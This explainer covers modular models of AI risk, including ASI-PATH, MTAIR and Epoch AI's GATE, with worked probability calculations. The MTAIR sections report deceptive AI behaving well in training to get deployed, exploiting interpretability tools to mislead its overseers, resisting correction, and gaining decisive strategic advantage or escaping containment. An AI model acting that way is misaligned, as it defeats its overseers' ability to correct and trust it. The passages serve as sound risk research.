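# Modular integrated models of AI risk

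## What a modular model of AI outcomes is and how it computes a result

A modular integrated model of AI risk combines several smaller models, each covering one subject, to estimate how the development of advanced AI might turn out. One module might forecast how quickly AI systems improve, another whether researchers will learn to control them in time, and another how companies and governments will act under competition. The modules pass results to one another, and the combined model produces a final figure, such as the probability of a catastrophe or a path of economic growth. Well-known examples are the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which maps the debates about AI catastrophe; GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI that connects computing power to economic growth; and the linked forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Some newer models trace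 the path from an AI system's abilities to one specific harm, such as losses from cyberattacks.

People build modular models because the chance of a bad outcome depends on things that different specialists study. Investment pays for computing power, and computing power speeds up technical progress. The pace of progress determines how long safety researchers have to do their work, and rivalry between firms and between states affects whether anyone waits for them to finish. A machine learning researcher may understand the first link or two well but know only as much about rivalry as a layperson who follows the news. The MTAIR team met this problem when it planned to consult specialists. It explains in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that machine learning researchers are the relevant experts on some of its questions, and cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists on others.

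A modular model makes experts' guesses about each part explicit, so that somebody who knows the subject can object to them. Asking many experts for the final probability and averaging their answers would be simpler, but each expert would have to guess privately at the unfamiliar parts, and the average would hide how they did it. Experts also often work from different implicit models, which makes their judgments hard to combine, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modeling AI risk. The methods, like the expertise, are spread across many fields. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count five research traditions that contribute to the field, including safety engineering and the measurement of cybersecurity risk, and conclude that none of them is enough alone.

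### Modules, interfaces and arrows

A module is a part of a larger model. It has its own variables and rules, takes inputs from other parts, and returns outputs to them. An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input, and the quantity passed between them is an interface variable. A parameter is a number, such as a growth rate or a probability, that somebody must set before the model can run. Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeler sets it and endogenous if the model computes it. Joining modules can make an exogenous quantity endogenous. For example, the speed of AI progress is exogenous to a model of safety research alone, but becomes endogenous once a second module computes it.

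Modelers usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. If no path of arrows leads back to its own start, the graph is a directed acyclic graph. It becomes a Bayesian network when the modeler gives every variable a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Each entry is a conditional probability, which is the probability of an event given that something else holds. An event's marginal probability is its overall probability when the values of the other variables are not specified.

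These tables are one practical reason to keep modules separate. A variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows, and no expert will fill in that many carefully. If most of that detail stays inside another module, which passes on only one or two yes-or-no summary variables, the table shrinks to two or four rows. But the summary variables must capture everything that matters to the module receiving them.

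### A worked example

A hypothetical model with three modules covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseers intend. Its final output is the probability that somebody deploys a powerful system that is not aligned.

| Module | Receives | Returns | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
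|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | nothing | takeoff speed | probability 0.3 | probability 0.7 |
| Safety | takeoff speed | whether alignment is unsolved in time | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Strategic | takeoff speed, alignment status | whether an unaligned system is deployed anyway | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The modules are linked by two interface variables. The technical module passes takeoff speed to the other two modules, and the safety module passes alignment status to the strategic module. The strategic module's values of 0.9 and 0.4 apply only where alignment is unsolved, because otherwise there is no unaligned system to deploy.

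To get the answer, follow each route to the bad outcome, multiply the probabilities along it, and add the routes together:

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.084 = 0.30

The calculation may be easier to follow as a count of 1,000 possible futures. Takeoff is fast in 300 of them. Alignment is unsolved in 240 of those 300, and somebody deploys the system anyway in 216 of those 240. Of the 700 futures with a slow takeoff, 210 have alignment unsolved, and 84 of these end in deployment. That makes 216 + 84 = 300 bad futures out of 1,000.

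We can use the same count to find other probabilities. Alignment is unsolved in 240 + 210 = 450 futures, so its marginal probability of being unsolved is 0.45, which is not one of the two numbers in the safety module. Of the 300 bad futures, 216 had a fast takeoff, so somebody who learned only that things had gone badly should raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 0.3 to 0.72. For these calculations, an arrow only has to mean that knowing one variable changes the probability of the next, not that the first causes the second.

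The model in this example stops at deployment. It would need a fourth module to estimate how likely the deployed system is to do serious harm. Without that module, 0.30 is the probability of a catastrophe only for someone who thinks that harm is certain.

### From single numbers to distributions

Nobody knows that the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.3. A modeler who thinks it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 can use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions and collecting the results. In this example the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. If *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff, then the overall risk is

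0.72*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) = 0.12 + 0.6*p*

because 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72 and 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12. If every value of *p* between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely, thousands of runs will give results spread evenly from 0.18 to 0.42, with an average of 0.30. A real model has dozens of uncertain parameters and no such convenient formula, so the modeler lets the computer draw the samples.

The spread of results is only as reliable as the input distributions. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that this method is subject to "garbage in, garbage out." They also point out that the graph is a strong assumption and hard to validate in full. If the strategic module lacks a variable for government intervention that it should have, even a million runs will not reveal the omission. Uncertainty about which variables and links belong in the model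 is called structural uncertainty.

### Models that run once and models that loop

In the three-module example, the technical module finishes before the safety module starts, and no module's result affects an earlier module. But if AI companies slow down when the estimated risk rises, the result of the last module affects the input to the first, and the graph has a loop.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.4 minus one third of the overall risk. Each quantity now depends on the other, so the modeler starts with a guess and repeats the calculation. If the first guess is a risk of zero, the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.4, and the formula above gives a risk of 0.36. Using 0.36 as the new risk lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 0.28 and the risk to 0.288. The next round gives 0.304 and about 0.302. Both figures converge on 0.3, the only pair of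 values that satisfies both rules, whereas a modeler who stopped after one pass would have reported a risk of 0.36. The rule for fast takeoff was chosen to reproduce the earlier answer.

A directed acyclic graph cannot show such a loop directly. Modelers usually get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that risk in one year affects the pace of progress in the next and no arrow points back in time. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but laborious, because each copy adds parameters to estimate. They note that most current AI risk models are snapshots that assume a fixed attack and a fixed defense.

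Climate economists have dealt with feedback for decades. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) defines an integrated assessment model as one that combines knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. He recalls that the first ones were energy models, to which researchers added an emissions model and later a carbon cycle and a small climate model. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018) describes the three modules in Nordhaus's own model. An economic module produces a path of carbon dioxide emissions, a carbon module turns emissions into a concentration in the atmosphere, and a climate module turns the concentration into a temperature. Warming then damages the economy that produced the emissions. Solving the modules together keeps the forecasts of economic output and emissions consistent with each other.

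### Fault trees and the ASI-PATH model

The other ancestor is the fault tree, which engineers use to work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The unwanted event, called the "top event", is at the top of a fault tree, and logic gates connect it to layers of contributing events below. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below the gate happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. When the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of the events below it happens. An event tree works forward from a first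 event through successive branches. The worked example above is, in effect, a small event tree.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, brought the fault tree to AI. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers one family of scenarios. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it grows into a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects), and the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, here meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. For the top event to occur, six conditions must all hold:

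- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Lower in the tree, a seed AI could come from a new design, from the emulation of a whole human brain, or from some other source. Brain emulation requires successfully scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and simulating it. Barrett and Baum lay an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, over the fault tree. The diagram has five decision nodes: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Each decision has a separate arrow to each bottom-level event it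 affects, because a review board, for example, might have a large effect on a large dedicated project but very little on an AI that emerges from a network.

Barrett and Baum also use the word "module", but in a programmer's sense, for a part of the tree that they define once and reuse. Their module X lists five ways in which an attempt at safe goals can fail, including a flawed theory, a faulty implementation and interference by an adversary. Module Y appears under each of the five and separates failure before takeoff from failure during it. X appears under three approaches to goal safety, so two small diagrams represent 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events. This saves space, but X and Y do not divide the work between disciplines such as economics and computer science.

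ASI-PATH has an unusual gate labeled "AND/OR?". People might build safety measures into the seed AI before takeoff or apply them during takeoff, and Barrett and Baum did not know whether either kind would suffice or both were necessary. Their gate leaves the question open, and they suggest running the model both ways, perhaps assigning a probability to each version. The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that the early measures fail with probability 0.5 and the later ones, independently, with probability 0.4. If either kind suffices, safety fails only when both do, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If both kinds are necessary, safety fails when either does, with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. A modeler who gives the two versions equal weight gets 0.45, although neither version produces that figure.

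Gates are easy to get wrong even without such doubts. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate this as requiring both a takeoff *and* an uncontained superintelligence. The second version fits their definition of containment better. The two would give quite different results if numbers were attached.

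Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities and treated every event as simply true or false, on the grounds that rigorous estimates would need much more research. Any such estimates would have to account for the branches not being independent. Barrett and Baum note that training an AI toward safe goals while it improves itself works only if takeoff is slow. A slow takeoff is also easier to contain. Takeoff speed therefore affects two branches, just as it feeds two modules in the worked example, and multiplying the branches' probabilities as if they were independent would give a wrong answer.

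### The Cottier and Shah map

Researchers who feared AI did so for different reasons. *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) aims to show which beliefs led to which worries and research plans. Its diagram contains 15 hypotheses, each phrased as a question. For example, will the first AI to match humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks behave like a single agent pursuing goals? Will its abilities arrive in a sudden jump? Do current machine learning methods scale to human level? Would a catastrophic failure be nearly impossible to see coming?

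Arrows for "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the questions to scenarios and approaches. A reader who expects a goal-directed agent is led toward the view that safety needs something close to mathematical proof. A reader who does not, and who also expects gradual progress, can rely more on fixing problems as they appear. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows show "flows of evidence or soft relations", not strict logical implication. This makes the map much looser than a fault tree. It has no gates, so even a reader with a firm probability for all 15 hypotheses could not calculate anything from it. But it also accommodates the views of people who reject the whole self-improvement story that ASI-PATH rests on.

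The map deliberately leaves out premises judged uncontroversial among safety researchers, and it focuses more on AI systems that work against people than on people who misuse AI. One commenter on the post pointed out that the hypotheses were all technical and omitted whether AI developers will be careful by default. The commenter argued that this affects the map's conclusions, since institutions determine whether people will correct course, however easy the technical facts make it. An author replied that this was a crux and that others were already working on larger, more detailed models. One of these, MTAIR, started from the map and aimed to turn it into a model that could produce numbers.

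## How the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project fits its modules together

MTAIR began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" The laboratory funded it for one year. Members from outside the laboratory, who had been volunteering, then continued it with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) list of grants includes $80,000 for David Manheim to study the structure of risks from AI. Manheim led the project with Aryeh Englander of the Applied Physics Laboratory and Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford.

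The team presented its model in 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) lists eight posts, generally written by the people who worked on the part of the model each post covers. Issa Rice and Sammy Martin wrote about analogies for machine intelligence, Eth wrote about the routes by which it might arrive, and Martin and Eth wrote about takeoff. Ben Cottier, co-author of the 2019 map, wrote about learned optimization and safety research, and joined Eth and Martin for the post on catastrophes. Eth also led the integration of the parts.

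### What an arrow means in MTAIR

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program that displays a quantitative model as nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes are single variables, and others are modules that contain their own diagrams. As in the three-module example, the arrows show inference. The team stresses that the graph is not itself a causal model, although some arrows run from cause to effect.

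In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) draw an arrow in the takeoff modules from the date at which advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs still missing. The arrow represents an inference rather than a cause, because a late date does not create extra breakthroughs but learning that advanced AI is fifty years away gives someone reason to think that many remain. Martin and Eth tell readers not to worry if this logic feels "backwards".

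The arrow from AI's arrival date to the number of missing breakthroughs would mislead a policymaker, because that number would stay the same if regulation delayed AI by ten years. The team hoped the finished model would help people choose between safety strategies, but someone would first have to work out which arrows are causal.

Many variables are used in several modules. To avoid drawing long arrows across the diagram, the team uses alias nodes, which are copies of a variable that appear in other modules and link back to the original. A reader who opens the module on catastrophes can then see that takeoff speed is one of its inputs. Influence between modules runs only one way, and the graph is acyclic. Some modules still seem to influence each other, because Analytica also draws an arrow between two modules when one contains an alias from the other.

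### How hard it is to improve intelligence

Much of the model concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. Before estimating when HLMI will arrive, the team considers how hard it is to make an intelligent system slightly more intelligent.

The module on analogies uses claims from five areas: human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain. For example, human ancestors' intelligence may have risen quickly without a matching rise in selection pressure, which would suggest that improvements were not getting much harder. The module also includes general beliefs about intelligence, such as whether it makes sense to compare minds on a single scale.

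A naive Bayes classifier combines the claims. Each claim has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the claim is if improvements are easy than if they are hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeler starts at even odds. If easy improvements make a uniform neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) twice as likely and a rapid rise in the intelligence of human ancestors 1.5 times as likely, then learning that both claims are true moves the odds to 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 1 in favor of easy improvements, or a probability of 75%.

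With this method, a neuroscientist can judge whether the neocortex is uniform without having any opinion about AI, and somebody else can judge how much that matters for machines. People often confuse these two judgments, and the team expects much more doubt about relevance than about the biology. The classifier is "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent within each world, which is questionable here. MTAIR counts the small size of the human genome separately from the evidence of neuroscience, although both are supposed to be signs of a simple brain design, so the classifier may count some of the same evidence twice.

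The module passes on four results: how hard improvements are near HLMI, whether they become rapidly harder beyond it, whether intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already available or on something slower, such as physical experiments.

### Seven paths to HLMI and five anchors

The hardware module divides an HLMI project's potential budget by the cost of computing power to calculate how much computing power the project could buy in each year.

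The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It follows the recent steep trend for an uncertain number of years and then grows with the world economy. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget instead rises to a share of the economy similar to what technology firms spend on research and development. If a government makes HLMI a national project, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, which the team compares with the Apollo and Manhattan programs. Computing power keeps getting cheaper until current chipmaking methods can no longer be improved. Its price then follows a new, uncertain trend, with some chance each year that the trend stops.

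The team compares this supply with the computing power that HLMI might require, using five reference points called anchors. Four come, with small changes, from a report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

- The human lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up: 86 billion neurons, times the computation per neuron per year, times 18 years. The team multiplies the result by a factor for what evolution has already built into a newborn.
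- The evolutionary anchor is the computation in all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans, plus the cost of simulating their surroundings. The team raises it in case evolution on Earth was lucky, and then divides it by a factor for how much faster engineers could work.
- The human genome anchor is the cost of training a model with as many parameters (here, the adjustable numbers inside an AI system) as the genome has bytes.
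- The neural network anchor is similar, but it sets the number of parameters by comparison with the computation in a human brain.
- The deep learning anchor, the team's own addition, extends the trend in how today's systems improve on tests as computing power grows.

These anchors feed seven possible paths to HLMI.

| Path | Computing power required | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolutionary anchor | An environment or dataset that rewards general intelligence |
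| Current deep learning with ordinary advances | Weighted mix of all five anchors, reduced by progress in algorithms | Enough suitable data |
| Deep learning combined with hand-designed symbolic methods | The deep learning requirement, times an adjustment | The symbolic methods |
| Cognitive science | Human lifetime anchor | An understanding of how the mind learns |
| Emulation or simulation of a whole brain | Depends on how finely the brain must be simulated | Scanning, neuroscience, a simulated body, and legal and social acceptance |
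| Brain-like components in a new arrangement | Human lifetime anchor | Some of the same neuroscience |
| Other methods | No separate estimate | A new idea, with a chance of about 9% a year |

The 9% is six proposed methods divided by the 65 years since the field began in 1956. Other entries are just as rough. For the symbolic and cognitive science paths, the team did not know how to model the chance of getting the software right and asked readers for suggestions.

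A path generally succeeds in the first year it has both the hardware and everything else it needs, and HLMI arrives when the earliest path succeeds. The team warns that taking the later of two dates within a path and taking the earliest date across paths bias the estimate in opposite directions, and that it does not know which bias is larger.

A separate method ignores how AI works and considers how often scientists succeed at very ambitious projects. The team's example uses nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer: two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. At that rate a new project might have even odds of success after about 44 years. But a long run of failure suggests that a problem is hard, so the team makes the yearly chance fall over time, using the formula

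1 / (*Y* + *m*)

where *Y* is the number of years of effort so far and *m* is a constant, about 44 here, that puts the halfway point in the right place. Counting from 1956, *Y* was 66 in 2022, which gives a chance of 1/110, or 0.9%, for that year. A similar calculation that compares HLMI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions gives about 0.3%. The team itself calls the list of three projects dubious, and a different list could easily double or halve the result.

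The remaining method extrapolates the automation of work and progress in the subfields of AI. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation uses one of the three methods, chosen at random according to their weights. The next modules require both the type of HLMI and its arrival time, but only the method based on the seven paths produces a type. The team had not decided how to supply the type when a run uses one of the other two methods.

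### Takeoff and the growth speedup

The takeoff modules receive the date and type of HLMI, the four results about the difficulty of improving intelligence, and an estimate of whether much more hardware will be available than the first HLMI needs. They return four results of their own, and Martin and Eth show how different settings of these correspond to well-known positions, such as those of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed skeptic.

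| Position | Intelligence explosion | Sudden jump around HLMI | Economic growth after HLMI | HLMI spread across many systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles in weeks to months | Yes |
| Skeptic | No | No | Doubles in years or longer | Yes |

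If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a sudden jump depends mainly on whether an AI system with slightly too little computing power is much worse than HLMI or only slightly worse. If software comes last, a jump may come from adding a missing piece without which the rest hardly works. The team's example is brain emulation, since a system 99% of the way to a working emulation presumably has far less than 99% of its abilities. Without such a piece, a jump is likely only if few breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth suggest counting up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs as "few", but they had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough.

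An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical, can come through software or hardware. The software route requires that improvements not become rapidly harder, that intelligence have no ceiling close to the human level, and that the pace depend on intelligence rather than slow physical processes. On the hardware route, machines design better hardware, which runs more machines, which design still better hardware. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* acknowledges that the two kinds of progress might cause an explosion together even if neither would be enough alone, but the model leaves this possibility out.

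The model uses these results to compute how much faster the economy grows once HLMI is mature. If there is an explosion, the economy's doubling time keeps shrinking until growth reaches physical limits. Otherwise, the economy settles into a new steady growth rate. The team estimates this rate from how growth sped up after the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which alone would suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, and adjusts it for how easy further improvements are. The estimate is a distribution covering several orders of magnitude.

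This growth speedup affects more of the later modules than most variables do. The model first uses it to estimate whether HLMI will be spread across many systems or concentrated in a few. Fast growth helps a leading project extend its lead before others can copy it, and makes keeping an innovation secret more profitable than selling it. Concentration is not inevitable in the model, however, because all projects might speed up together.

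These modules use a single variable for intelligence, capability and economic usefulness. In Martin and Eth's example of how this could go wrong, more computing power might raise a language model's accuracy on a test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly as the trend predicts, yet turn a system that can write news articles into one that can run a company. Usefulness would then make a huge jump that the accuracy scores don't show. The available evidence about trends comes mostly from tests of this kind, but the next modules need a measure of usefulness.

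### Whether people can correct an unsafe system

The module on learned optimization covers one way training could produce an AI system with the wrong goal. A mesa-optimizer is a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) gives the example of a program trained to find its way out of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The program may learn to search very efficiently for red doors, which works until it is given a maze whose exit is not a red door.

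Mesa-optimization causes a failure in HLMI only if four conditions hold. The system must contain a mesa-optimizer, its goal must match the intended one only in training, the mismatch must be dangerous, and its overseers must fail to stop its deployment. The module defines each condition given the ones before it, so a modeler with probabilities for all four could multiply them. The first condition depends on the type of HLMI, because deep learning and evolutionary algorithms both involve a training process that could produce a mesa-optimizer, but brain emulation does not. Another naive Bayes classifier adds evidence from present-day machine learning, from firms in an economy, and from humans as products of natural selection.

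The most worrying case is a system that behaves well in training in order to be deployed. Cottier compares it to an employee who works hard during a trial period and slacks off once he has the job. This part of the model treats safety research as a set of factors that reduce particular probabilities. One of these factors, tools meant to make a system's reasoning visible, could instead increase the risk, because a deceptive system might exploit flaws in the tools and give its overseers more confidence when they are actually less safe.

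The result goes to a module on incorrigibility, a system's resistance to human correction. Other modules cover the success of different safety research programs, and these connect to the rest of the model at several places. Research on keeping systems correctable lowers incorrigibility. Research on giving AI systems the right values from the start feeds a separate module on aligning HLMI ahead of time. Progress in some programs also raises the chance that AI systems can do the remaining safety work themselves. Early HLMI might then improve safety faster than it improves capabilities, which would give people another way to correct course. The team calls these connections approximate because it was still working out the ways in which many of the programs were supposed to reduce risk.

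The model then combines everything into "Misaligned HLMI", which requires that HLMI arrives, that people cannot correct its behavior as they go, and that nobody has aligned it in advance. The growth speedup affects the second requirement, because fast progress leaves less time to notice and fix bad behavior. It has less effect on alignment done in advance, which does not depend on catching mistakes later. If the model's structure is right, a reader who expects a very fast takeoff should therefore put more weight on research into aligning HLMI in advance.

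### Decisive strategic advantage and loss of control

MTAIR's final outputs are "points of no return", the team's term for situations that would very likely lead to a catastrophe. The project does not model the catastrophe itself.

In one group of scenarios, a single project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might do so by forming an alliance of HLMI systems, acting before competitors exist, or defeating existing competitors. In each case, governments and other institutions must fail to prevent it. The inputs include the growth speedup and whether HLMI is spread across many systems.

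The module includes a calculation for a project that outgrows the rest of the world without attacking or manipulating anyone. Suppose the leading project accounts for 1% of the world economy when it reaches HLMI, and the other 99% stops growing. The project must grow 99-fold to match everyone else, which takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doublings. That is about 6.6 months if it doubles every month, or 6.6 years if it doubles every year. A one-year lead over its rivals would be long enough in the first case but not in the second. The hardware and timing modules supply the sizes of the project and the world economy, and the takeoff module supplies the growth rate. The team planned to estimate the lead from the history of large engineering projects.

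The team uses half the world economy as an upper limit on what a project would need to gain a decisive advantage, though much less might be enough. It points out that Hitler took over Germany mostly by political manipulation, without first owning half of it, and that Napoleon built his army while conquering Europe. But if these comparisons don't hold for AI, a project might have to control a large share of the world's resources. The team therefore adds a variable for the chance of gaining a decisive advantage in other ways, and gives it a very wide range of uncertainty.

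A catastrophe of this kind requires a leading project that gains the advantage and is misaligned. The AI may have the wrong goals, or it may faithfully serve people with terrible goals. The second possibility is misuse, which the 2019 map emphasized less.

The other group of scenarios, called loss of control, applies only if nobody gains a decisive advantage. The team models three:

- Many HLMI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and human influence gradually fades.
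- Systems that seek influence fail together in a sudden and irreversible breakdown.
- Competition between people who use AI destroys most of what they value, even though the AI does what its users intend.

The first two require misaligned HLMI and a society that depends on it, since otherwise people could switch it off or recover. Faster economic growth makes this dependence more likely.

Faster growth therefore has two opposing effects on the probability of these two scenarios. It makes a decisive advantage more likely, which rules them out, but it also makes dependence more likely, which they require. If slow growth gives a 20% chance of a decisive advantage and, failing that, a 50% chance of dependence, the chance that both conditions for losing control hold is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If fast growth raises those figures to 50% and 70%, the result falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If it raises them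 to 30% and 70% instead, the result rises to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The diagram alone can't settle which figures are right, so this part of the model needs numbers to determine whether faster growth makes loss of control more likely.

### What the team left out

The team acknowledged gaps in the model. Its graph is acyclic, so it handles feedback poorly. Spending on hardware should lower hardware costs as manufacturers gain experience, and lower costs should affect spending, but the model includes neither effect. It also omits AI's effect on economic growth before HLMI arrives.

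The team thinks the modules on catastrophe are too binary. They do not include the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control, or that some HLMI systems are aligned while others are not. The second omission is serious because aligned systems might be the main defense against misaligned ones.

The module on whether HLMI will behave like an agent pursuing goals, which affects whether it seeks power, was still under construction and had no post of its own. Three of the anchors assume that training a system for a longer task takes proportionally more computing power. The team doubts this, since learning to write a 1,000-page book presumably does not take 100 times as much training as learning to write a 10-page one, but it had not worked out what to put in the model if the assumption is false.

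### From the map to a smaller model

MTAIR planned to draw the map first, then fill it with probabilities from experts and run the resulting model. By the end of the series, the team had a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers, but had tested its methods for consulting experts only internally, according to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*.

The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), completed the map and brought the work together in one document. It covers the same topics as the forum posts, from analogies to failure modes, and describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take probabilities as inputs. Neither the abstract nor the posts include a probability of catastrophe.

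The project later built a model for calculating the probability of existential catastrophe, but based it on a different argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents this interactive model, built in Analytica. Its core is a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs from the development of AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation, through their misalignment and the damage they do, to a permanent catastrophe. Users enter their own probabilities for the steps. The model also includes general reasons to distrust such arguments, such as the poor record of long-range forecasts. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces the model's diagram, in which Carlsmith's argument forms the "inside view", alongside priors from outside the argument and a set of weights.

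This structure is much smaller than the 2021 map, and the reasons given for that are relevant to modular models in general. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that merging several people's ideas into one coherent model is "really tough" because different arguments often rest on incompatible concepts. It proposes instead to treat whole models as competing experts and weigh their answers against each other. This avoids having to connect modules from different worldviews, but it loses much of what the map offered, since a weighted average of two models does not show where they disagree.

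The shorter chain had its own difficulty, which became clear when one member of the project held a workshop on the model. To estimate the chance that misaligned systems would cause large-scale damage, participants had to consider worlds in which aligned AI was already helping with defense, worlds in which earlier accidents had provoked a strong response, and worlds in which a dangerous system appeared too suddenly for anyone to react, and then add up the results in their heads. The 2021 map had at least given takeoff speed its own module. Several participants wanted to split the alignment step into two estimates, one of how hard it is to build an aligned system and another of how likely somebody is to build a misaligned one.

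## How the GATE model joins computing power, automation and economic growth

Epoch AI built its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, around the feedback between spending and technical progress, which MTAIR leaves out. Investment produces more capable AI, AI automates more of the world's work, and the extra output funds more investment. GATE otherwise covers much less than MTAIR and has no variable for misalignment, misuse or any other harm.

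Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, divide the model into three modules:

| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Spending on chips and research | Effective compute |
| Automation | Effective compute, split between training AI and running it | Share of tasks AI can do, number of "digital workers" |
| Macroeconomic | Digital workers, human workers, other capital | Output, and the next round of spending |

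### Spending buys effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the number of arithmetic operations a job takes, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. In symbols,

*C* = *Q* × *S*

where *C* is effective compute, *Q* is the number of operations the world's AI hardware can perform in a year, and *S* is the efficiency of software, which starts at 1 in 2025.

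The stock of hardware changes each year by

*H* × *i* − 0.3*Q*

Here *H* is the number of operations per year that a dollar of new hardware provides, and *i* is spending on hardware, not counting the extra cost of expanding quickly. The 0.3 means that 30% of the hardware fails or becomes obsolete each year, a rate based on chip failures in the Titan supercomputer. Expanding quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, hardware costs 3.75 times the list price when added at a rate of half the existing stock per year, and ten times the list price at a rate of the whole stock per year.

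Research raises both *H* and *S*. For software, the yearly growth rate of *S* is

θ × *R*^λ / *S*^φ

where ^ means "to the power of", *R* is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match recent progress. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The default φ is 0.32, so once software is ten times as efficient, the same budget produces about half the growth rate. Hardware follows a formula of the same kind, and both kinds of progress slow to nothing as they approach assumed physical or mathematical limits. One difference between them affects the timing of investment: a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, but a better chip design improves only the chips people buy afterward.

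### Effective compute becomes digital workers

The automation module lines up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Training compute determines how far along the line AI can go. With the default settings, the share of tasks AI can do is

*f* = 0.1 + 0.15 × (log₁₀ *E* − 30.5)

where *E* is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for how long the system can run on each task. The share stays at 10% until *E* reaches 10^30.5 operations and hits 100% at 10^36.5. In between, each tenfold increase in *E* automates another 15% of all tasks.

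In GATE, letting a system run 100 times longer on a task counts as ten times more training. The model allows running times up to 100,000 times longer, equivalent to about 300 times more training, so a training run of about 10^28 operations is enough to reach the point where *f* starts to rise. That is 200 times the largest run at the start of the simulation, but only one year's worth of the computing power available for running AI in the model in 2025. The simulated economy therefore begins close to the takeoff point, which probably helps explain why its growth accelerates so soon.

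The digital workers run on the computing power left over from training. The number of digital workers on a task equals the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to replace one human worker. This amount ranges from 10^15 operations per year for the easiest tasks, based on a 1990s character-recognition program, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computation in a human brain. The starting supply of 10^28 operations per year could therefore run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI were already trained to do it.

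### Digital workers raise output

The macroeconomic module first combines the work done on all tasks into one quantity, *W*:

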